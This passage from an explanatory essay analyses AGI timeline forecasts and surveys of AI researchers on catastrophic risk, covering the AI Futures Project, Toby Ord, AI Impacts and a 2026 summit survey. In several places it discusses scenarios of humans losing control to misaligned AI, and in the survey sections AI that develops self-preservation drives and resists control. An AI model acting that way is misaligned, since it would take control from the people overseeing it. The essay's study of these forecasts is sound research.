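The authors accepted some of the blame, conceding in the correction that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's name had helped make people focus on dates more than the team expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. He still thinks the scenario persuaded many people that AGI could come soon, which was one of its aims.

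A scenario has to take place in some year, but *AI 2027* could have printed its authors' medians directly under the title. The same group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a plan the group recommends, in which governments deliberately slow AI down. Anyone who sees only the two titles could reasonably think the group had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

### Four figures that could each be called "the forecast"

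The correction separates four things that the coverage had mixed together: the modal year, the median date, the arrival date with median parameters (the model's output from a single run with every input set to its median), and the authors' all-things-considered forecast. That forecast also has a mode and a median, so a complete label for a date has to state whether it comes from the model or the authors and which point on the distribution it marks.

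A run with median inputs can give a different result from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median length of each stage is one year, so a run with median inputs finishes in two years. But both stages are short only 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, at least one takes ten years, and the median for the whole project is eleven years.

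Lifland's forecasts show a milder version of this effect. One of his milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AXRP interview, his median was about 2032 for this milestone and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Each stage might take far longer than its median, and these long cases push the later date back. A reader who subtracts the first date from the second will therefore overestimate how long he expects AGI to take after the Automated Coder.

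The adjustment from model to personal view can be just as large. In April 2025 two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone. Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for possible errors or omissions in the model. In January 2026 he placed the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the new model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the last stretch too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Quoting the model's dates as his would have put his Automated Coder forecast too early and his AGI forecast too late.

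### The forecasts after January

The story that AGI was getting further away was out of date within three months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, which put Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029, only about a year later than it was when *AI 2027* came out.

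Most of the change came from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks (in human working time) that AI systems can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo had thought that this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now estimated that it was doubling every four. He also lowered the task length that he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that second revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. The required length was a judgement that better measurements of the trend could not have settled.

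In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader took the charts to mean a 50% chance of AGI by July 2029 and asked whether this included an AI able to design and program a robot that wins a university-level competition, if people handled the physical work. The answer was yes. Another reader asked for a chart of how the full probability distributions had changed over time, since the post charted only the medians.

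The latest formal forecast in the AI Futures Project's list of posts dates from August 2026. It added two ways of predicting automated coding, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from AI companies' revenue, and the dates moved slightly closer again. The project had previously been vague about the pace of development it assumed, but its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A treaty that delayed AGI to 2040 would therefore not prove such a forecast wrong. The probabilities are also conditional, so anyone who wants the overall chance of AGI by some year has to allow separately for a slowdown.

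Kokotajlo gave a newer figure in November, in a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He considered it "slightly more likely than not" that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. That puts more than half of the probability in 2027, so that year is both the mode and the median for the milestone. Erdil's median for full automation, a broader milestone, was 2040.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host, Patel (2026), made Kokotajlo's position sound more extreme by introducing him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think so, but that people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. His correction changed the event and added a condition, but didn't put a number on the probability. In his written summary,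 Patel also reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year", but elsewhere in the summary he reports that Kokotajlo puts the probability of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%.

### Stating a range instead of a year

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters should stop summarising their timelines with one year. His 2026 Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, uses Kokotajlo's forecast from before the April update as an example. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of AGI by then, and his median was 2030. The range from the 10% to the 90% quantile was 2027 to after 2050, with a one in five chance that AGI would arrive outside it. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five.

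He suggests US presidential terms as a more useful unit. On the same forecast, AGI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government could plan much more easily with those four numbers than with "2030", because they show how likely it is that someone else will be in charge when AGI arrives.

Ord argues for broad timelines partly because informed people with different kinds of expertise have disagreed for years. A narrow forecast therefore requires great confidence that one's equals are wrong. Many of those people also have broad distributions. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Disagreement is a good reason to widen a forecast, but it can't show by how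 much. If the experts share evidence and blind spots, even the full range of their opinions could be too narrow.

He also worries about the reaction if 2027 ends without a transformation. Many people heard of *AI 2027* through reports that treated it as a sharp prediction, and Ord expects some of them would then dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone concerned about AI risk. In the forecast that Lifland described to AXRP, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that would be only weak evidence against his forecast, which gave that outcome about an 80% chance.

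People with a broad distribution over arrival dates can still choose to work mainly on the early part of it. As described earlier, Colbourn argued for planning around the 10% date rather than the median because a catastrophe would be so harmful. Lifland finds slow transitions from automated coding to superintelligence plausible but less pressing, because people can deal with them later. Ord accepts that the world should hedge against early arrival, when it will be least prepared, and that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be in future. But he objects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on short timelines. Some useful projects, such as founding a research field, take years to produce results, so people can't leave them to the last minute.

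Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's distribution, with a median of 2030, it would keep less than half. Both distributions are very broad, but the case for starting the book is quite different under each. A forecaster who publishes a range should therefore also publish the median.

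### Two forecasts from Google DeepMind

Two founders of Google DeepMind have given timelines for AGI in different forms. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis gave a range of two to three years, meaning 2028 or 2029, in an interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine.

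Legg's 50% makes 2028 his median year. Hassabis gave two dates and no probability. If he meant an 80% interval, he is far more certain than Kokotajlo, whose interval covered more than twenty years. If he meant roughly where his median lies, his forecast may have as long a tail as Kokotajlo's. The French headline kept only the earlier date, with AGI arriving as early as 2028, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, kept only the later one.

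Legg and Hassabis made similar-looking forecasts about different milestones. Legg defined minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis sets a standard closer to Legg's full AGI. He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity.

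If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034 on Legg's estimate of the gap between them. Hassabis's range ends in 2029, so he may well expect the more demanding milestone sooner than Legg does.

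## The AI Impacts surveys: how wording moves both the date and the risk

Legg and Hassabis defined AGI differently and gave their dates in different forms, so we can't tell from their interviews how far their beliefs differ. A survey can separate the effect of wording from differences in belief by randomly assigning similar people different versions of a question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers this way four times since 2016.

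The latest results come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, described them in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research two years later. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but the group does not appear to have released them. The figures below therefore describe researchers' views roughly a year after ChatGPT launched.

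Opinion may well have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. But the same people could answer a question about policy and one about optimism differently, even if they were asked both at the same time.

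### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and about 15% replied. It randomly assigned the questions each person saw. The main milestone for 1,714 people was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

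Half the respondents got three fixed years and gave a probability for each, while the other half got three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The analysts fitted the gamma curves described earlier, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year.

Averaging the years instead would not have made sense, because a few answers were enormous. In the raw data that Adamczewski published, the median answer for the number of years until a 10% chance of full automation of labour was 40, while the mean was about 508,000.

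Averaging probabilities can also mislead. If half of a group gives an event a 90% chance by 2100 and the other half gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which nobody believes. Adamczewski found a somewhat similar pattern in the answers about occupations, which for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The survey's 50% date for full automation, 2116, is therefore roughly when the two clusters average to 50%, and it may match few individuals' own estimates. The 80% date, calculated the same way, is 2843.

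### Naming a year or naming a probability

Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The versions were assigned at random and the groups were large, so the wording must account for most of the difference.

The median raw answers show the same pattern before any curve fitting.

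| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

One group's typical answer implies a 50% chance at twenty years, and the other's implies 30%. Wording also affects answers about ordinary jobs. When AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% of respondents chose 2043 or later.

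Nobody has established why. Asking for the year by which a milestone is 90% likely may suggest that it will eventually arrive, which leaves a person who doubts this with no natural answer. If asked for the chance within ten years, the same person can write zero. The order in which people think may matter too, since starting with a year rather than with a probability such as 50% requires them to imagine a particular decade.

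AI Impacts does not know which version of the question is more accurate, so it weights them equally. The combined 50% date is 2047, which is 24 years after the survey and falls between two answers that are 17 years apart. A laboratory's founder may likewise give an earlier forecast when asked for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving than when asked how likely AGI is by 2035.

The effect of wording is larger than the change that drew attention to the survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is still informative because AI Impacts used the same wording and the same mix of versions in both years. Even the version that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. But someone who compared one survey's fixed-years answer with another's fixed-probabilities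 answer could easily find a shift of this size even if opinion had not changed.

Dates can also move later. In 2019, another team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*.

### All tasks or all occupations

The second timing effect is much larger. Researchers who answered about tasks gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and those who answered about occupations gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The date for full automation should therefore be about the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier, but it has been more than sixty years later in all three published surveys.

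Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and they are careful about calling all of it a framing effect, because the two sets of questions differ in more than one word. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date is a conditional forecast and the 2116 date is an unconditional one. The people asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Working through these examples may have made them more cautious.

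In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added two possible explanations suggested by their trial interviews. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". They may also take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The condition about science could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. On the averaged curves, all tasks have a 50% chance by 2047 and all occupations have less than 20%. If respondents see these as the same event, its chance by 2047 must be at least 50% multiplied by the chance that science escapes major disruption until then. For the result to stay below 20%, the chance of escaping must be under 40%, so respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science within 24 years at over 60%.

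Physical work is also a doubtful explanation. When respondents named jobs likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77). If they had been thinking mainly of manual skill, they would more likely have named electricians or plumbers.

The gap also appears before anyone reaches the question about all occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. People who saw the task questions with fixed years gave a median 10% chance of HLMI within ten years. HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. This counts against the idea that people gave late dates only because they were picturing the hardest job.

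AI Impacts could test the explanations by adding the condition about science to some of the occupation questions, or by removing the list of jobs from others. It has mostly kept the questions the same to compare results across years, and the cause of the gap has remained unknown since 2016.

Readers rarely learn that there are two dates. Adamczewski checked twenty publications that cite the preprint and found seven that reported at least one date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both that and the date for occupations. A third estimate supports a date close to 2047. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it, and projections at that rate reached human level in a median of 19 years. But human level in one area is easier to reach than superiority at every task, so the projection does little to rule out a later date for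 HLMI.

Adamczewski's solution was to pool the two groups with equal weight, which gave the median year of 2073 mentioned earlier. This prevents readers from choosing the date they like, although the result doesn't exactly match the answers to either question. Pooling also makes the disagreement look wide. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the probabilities runs from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski notes that part of this range comes from wording, so one could equally say that expert opinion is unstable.

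### Four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person then received one of three more direct questions, which all began "What probability do you put on" and were about a specific cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third was the first with "within the next 100 years" added.

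| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last three shares as people giving "at least" 10% in one place and more than 10% in another. For the control question, only "at least" can be right, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

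The share of people giving at least 10% was 51% on the control question and 47% on the plain one, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. The medians were further apart, at 10% and 5%. At most about 3% of those who answered the plain question chose a number between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers was enough to move the median from one to the other. If the difference is real, it reflects a logical mistake, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Naming a mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine.

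The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when people assumed that HLMI would exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports that the survey's mean was 16.2% for the plain question, which made no such assumption. In the earlier formula, 9% is the survey's closest figure to c, the danger once the technology exists, and 16.2% is closer to the overall risk. The overall risk should be the smaller of the two unless much of the danger comes from AI that falls short of HLMI, but here it is the larger.

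The form of the answer is a likely cause of this. People who divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the four that are not extremely bad, while the plain question names no alternatives. Different samples can't be the cause, because the people who answered the plain question had also answered the one about HLMI. Because the answer formats differ, dividing the overall risk from one of these questions by c from another is not a sound way to estimate the chance that HLMI arrives.

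### A time limit that hardly matters

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5%. The share of people giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the 14.4% figure.

A small drop makes sense if researchers expect most of the danger to come within the next hundred years. The averaged curve for tasks gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2110. If the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives and a catastrophe follows quickly, at least 80% of the total risk falls within the hundred years. The ratio of the two means, 14.4 to 16.2, is 89%, which is consistent with that. The curve for occupations fits less well because it gives full automation little more than a 50% chance within a hundred years and at least 80% eventually. Under the same assumptions, the ratio should then be between 50% and 65%.

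The other explanation is that many respondents gave a general impression of how dangerous AI is and paid little attention to the time limit. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict similar answers for a period as long as a century. Asking about the next twenty years would help. On the tasks curve, HLMI has less than a 50% chance of arriving by then, so respondents who considered the limit should give a much lower risk.

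AI Impacts concludes more modestly that if the typical researcher gives at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years, the chance over all time must be at least as high. This holds even if respondents ignored the hundred-year limit, because they were then in effect answering about all time.

The press usually reported the result as a risk of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024, which all gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise calls the 14.4% an "extinction risk". Both phrasings omit the permanent disempowerment that the direct questions included. Grace lists it as a real weakness of the survey that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in other kinds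 of disaster.

A journalist could correctly report the average researcher's estimate of the risk as 5%, 9%, 10%, 14.4% or 16.2%, depending on the question and on whether "average" means the median or the mean. For every version of the question, more than half of respondents gave at least 5%.

### Who answered

Scientific American suggested the survey might lean towards an alarmist view, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part. Refusals can bias the results if they are common and the people who refuse differ from those who answer. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying respondents $50, sending reminders and using an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction.

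Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median risk estimate was also 5%, so it seems unlikely that people already committed to worrying about AI produced the result. But sceptics may still have declined to take part. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions.

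If that estimate is right, it would not overturn the 5% median. Of every 100 people contacted, 15 answered and 85 did not, so one in ten non-respondents means eight or nine people who declined on principle. Suppose all of them would have put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, 58% of whom gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Then 53 of the 100 would still give at least 5%. That majority would disappear if about one in six non-respondents were sceptics of this kind, which is not far above the estimated one in ten, so the median is fairly secure only against a small boycott.

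Grace also responds to the criticism that the answers depend on wording. She writes that AI Impacts found this in its early surveys and has kept every version since then so that readers can see the effect. She accepts that the predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but thinks they still refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Refuting that claim requires only a rough lower limit on concern, which the risk questions provide. A government choosing between preparing for 2047 and preparing for 2116 needs far more precision than the timing questions can offer.

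### Asking what worries people most

A larger survey seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to see whether the public debate reflected their opinions. Respondents answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The University College London team announced the results under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

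The two results are compatible. Someone can give human extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening or because they think it is nearly certain to get worse. AI Impacts' own respondents showed a similar pattern when asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", more than for any other scenario. For AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% did.

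An open question has the advantage of showing which concerns come to mind first, because it doesn't prompt researchers to think of extinction. The UCL team values the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks and doesn't claim that they predict anything. But an open question can't show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is, since a risk that everyone ranks second would never appear in the answers. A probability question can't show how much of a researcher's concern is about extinction.

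The UCL survey also has a larger problem with participation. Grace points out that its response rate was 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL survey's greater size doesn't correct for this. If people with strong opinions are more likely to reply, inviting more people in the same way makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

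### Reusing a question with new wording

The Harvard study shows that borrowing a question does not guarantee comparable answers. It adapted AI Impacts' plain question for the audience of a public event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40% to 60% range. The mean for the AI researchers was 16.2%.

The paper lists several reasons for the difference. The audience had chosen to attend and was a different population from AI researchers. More than two years had passed, during which AI had improved considerably. Its question also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and asked people to pick a range, whereas AI Impacts had let respondents type any number.

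Any of these changes could have raised the answers. If respondents took "unimpeded" to mean without regulation or other interference, they gave a conditional forecast instead of an overall one, and the condition excluded some of the ways disaster might be avoided. Ranges can also raise the mean, because someone who would have typed 1% is counted at the midpoint of the lowest range. Since everything changed at once, we can't tell how much each change contributed, and the 34-point difference between the means is not evidence that concern has tripled since 2023.

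The design is better suited to measuring how the audience's views shifted, because people answered the same question, with the same ranges, before and after the event. To compare the audience with AI researchers, the survey would have had to show the original question to a random half of the audience. Even then, the comparison would have covered only one answer format, and other researchers have found that asking for "1 in X" odds instead of percentages can lower estimates far more than any of these changes.

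### The dates and risks of the same people

Most of AI Impacts' respondents gave both a timeline and a risk estimate, so its data contain well over two thousand pairs of answers. The main text of Grace and colleagues' paper reports both but never relates a respondent's timeline to their risk estimate.

Comparisons between groups conflict on whether earlier dates go with higher risk. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median risk was higher. But between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier while the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Neither pattern shows whether an individual who expects HLMI sooner also thinks it more dangerous, because people educated in Asia may differ from other respondents in many ways that affect both answers, and the two surveys questioned different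 samples.

AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can check how respondents' dates relate to their risk estimates. An analyst would have to compare people who saw the same version of the timing questions, because otherwise a late date might reflect only the wording. Two milestones and two ways of asking make four groups, the smallest with about 390 people. The best risk question is the one that assumes HLMI will exist, because everyone received it and a late date does not automatically lower the answer, as it would for a question about the next hundred years.

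## Surveys that ask the same people for a date and a risk

A much smaller survey has related people's dates to their risk estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leading figures in existential risk work, asked attendees when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a permanent catastrophe was. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers.

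The survey defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the definition required only that someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing and, optionally, the year for a 25% chance. They also gave a probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

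| Question | Answers | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year for a 25% chance of AGI | 48 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Year for a 50% chance of AGI | 59 | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The mean risk was 34%, well above the median, partly because nine people answered 70% or more. The 25% is not strictly a p(doom) for AI, because the question didn't mention AI and one respondent thought most of the danger lay in the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

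Half of the respondents gave a 50% date between 2031 and 2036. That narrow range shows how much their medians differ, but each person may be far less certain than it suggests. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195. People who all shared his distribution would have given the same median despite that uncertainty. The Summit survey didn't ask for any date later than the 50% one, so the later half of everyone's timeline is missing.

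Subtracting one median date from the other is as unreliable here as with Lifland's forecasts, partly because eleven people skipped the 25% question. In polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median year for the world turning "crazy" was about one year after the median year for AGI. When the pollster matched each person's own answers, the gap was about three years.

### A correlation of −0.25

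The correlation between respondents' 50% dates and their risk estimates was −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks. A straight-line relationship with the dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of −0.25). Someone who guessed the group's mean risk for every respondent would typically be off by about 24 percentage points. Knowing each person's date would reduce that to about 23.

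With only 59 people, chance could have moved the correlation a lot. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so among similar people, their dates might account for almost a quarter of the variation in their risk estimates or for none of it. The 95% confidence interval for the mean risk is 28% to 40%.

The formula R(T) = F(T) × c predicts a weak correlation here. Everyone's 50% date was 2045 or earlier, at least 55 years before 2100, so most respondents probably thought AGI was very likely by 2100. If F(2100) is close to 100% for nearly everyone, it can't explain risks that range from 5% to 95%. Most of the difference must then come from c, from dangers other than AGI, or from how respondents interpreted the question. A question about catastrophe before 2035 would probably have produced a stronger correlation, because respondents disagreed much more about whether AGI will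 exist by then.

Individuals may also still think timing matters, despite this result. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 10%, while another expects it in 2045 and puts the risk at 40%. Both might believe that AGI would be twice as dangerous in 2030 as in 2045, even though the researcher who expects it later gives the higher risk. To learn how each person thinks timing affects risk, a survey has to ask them about more than one scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts on a regular panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises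 the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

### Dates and spending priorities

The Summit survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, near the neutral midpoint. When the organisers split the answers by respondents' median AGI date, those with medians up to 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those with later medians leaned substantially towards fewer.

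The later group included anyone with a median of 2035, twelve years earlier than the 2047 date from AI Impacts' question about tasks, so its members were hardly sceptics about AGI. They may have thought that existing researchers had enough time, or that other problems were more neglected. Since people with earlier dates also tended to give higher risks, the split could reflect their risk estimates as much as their dates. Comparing people who gave the same risk but different dates would help to separate the two, but with 59 respondents, few such comparisons are possible.

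One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have wanted every budget to grow. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Any of them who assumed a fixed budget had to take those resources from other problems, so a vote for "less" on misaligned AI doesn't necessarily mean they thought the danger was small.

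### Different readings of the same questions

Respondents' comments show that they interpreted the risk question differently. One excluded from the risk any future in which considered human preferences keep a major influence, even if present-day humans are gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". A third counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. If humanity deliberately handed power to AIs that shared many of its values, the third respondent would not count this as disempowerment, but the second might. Some of the 90-point range in risk estimates could therefore come from respondents defining terms differently.

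Separate questions avoid part of this problem. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked one question about mass loss of life and another about disempowerment. The median answer to each was 15%, though only about a dozen people responded.

The AGI definition caused a smaller difference. It allows for up to 10% of roles that machines can't do, but one respondent noted that manual work and jobs that need a human-like body, such as construction, cutting hair and waiting tables, make up more than that, so AGI in this sense requires capable robots. Another respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone, which is a large adjustment when the middle half of the 50% dates spans only five years.

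### Who attended and what they had read

The organisers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves attention. The same selection affects the dates, because someone who doesn't expect AGI until the next century has less reason to join the field. It may also have weakened the correlation between date and risk. People who expect AGI late and consider it fairly safe are the least likely to attend, and their answers would have made the correlation more strongly negative. Among AI researchers in general, a person's date could predict their risk estimate better than it does here.

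The critic of the budget question also objected to how the organisers chose and prepared the respondents. He said they invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, gave them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Several memos called for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, the cause that received the most support in the survey.

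An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group and that the reading could have had some effect, but thought the critic had exaggerated it. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of aligned AI proved popular. The organiser also thought it likely that many people had answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have complete data. Comparing early answers with late ones could give some idea of the effect. The objection applies mainly to the spending priorities, which the memos argued about, and less to the dates and risks.

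### The beliefs behind a risk estimate

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs that divide experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews. They then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again.

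The answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. On the first rating, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, while 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, perhaps because they believe that public debate exaggerates a real danger.

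Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract, however, gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Familiarity with the idea had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, about as weak as the Summit's correlation between date and risk. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The assigned texts had no clear effect on opinions, although a short excerpt is a weak test of what deeper knowledge would do.

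Field's results can't be compared with the Summit's medians, because Field asked for neither a forecast date nor a risk probability. The paper's "timelines" are answers to when we *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Someone who chose "eventually, but not soon" may well expect AGI within two years.

Reasons like those Field collected would still add information to a date and a risk. Two people might both give 2033 and 25% for different reasons. One thinks that AI will stay obedient and fears that a dictator will use it, while the other fears that AI will resist control. Strong evidence that advanced models always accept shutdown would reassure only the second person, because the first already expected AI to obey.

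### Other surveys with both answers

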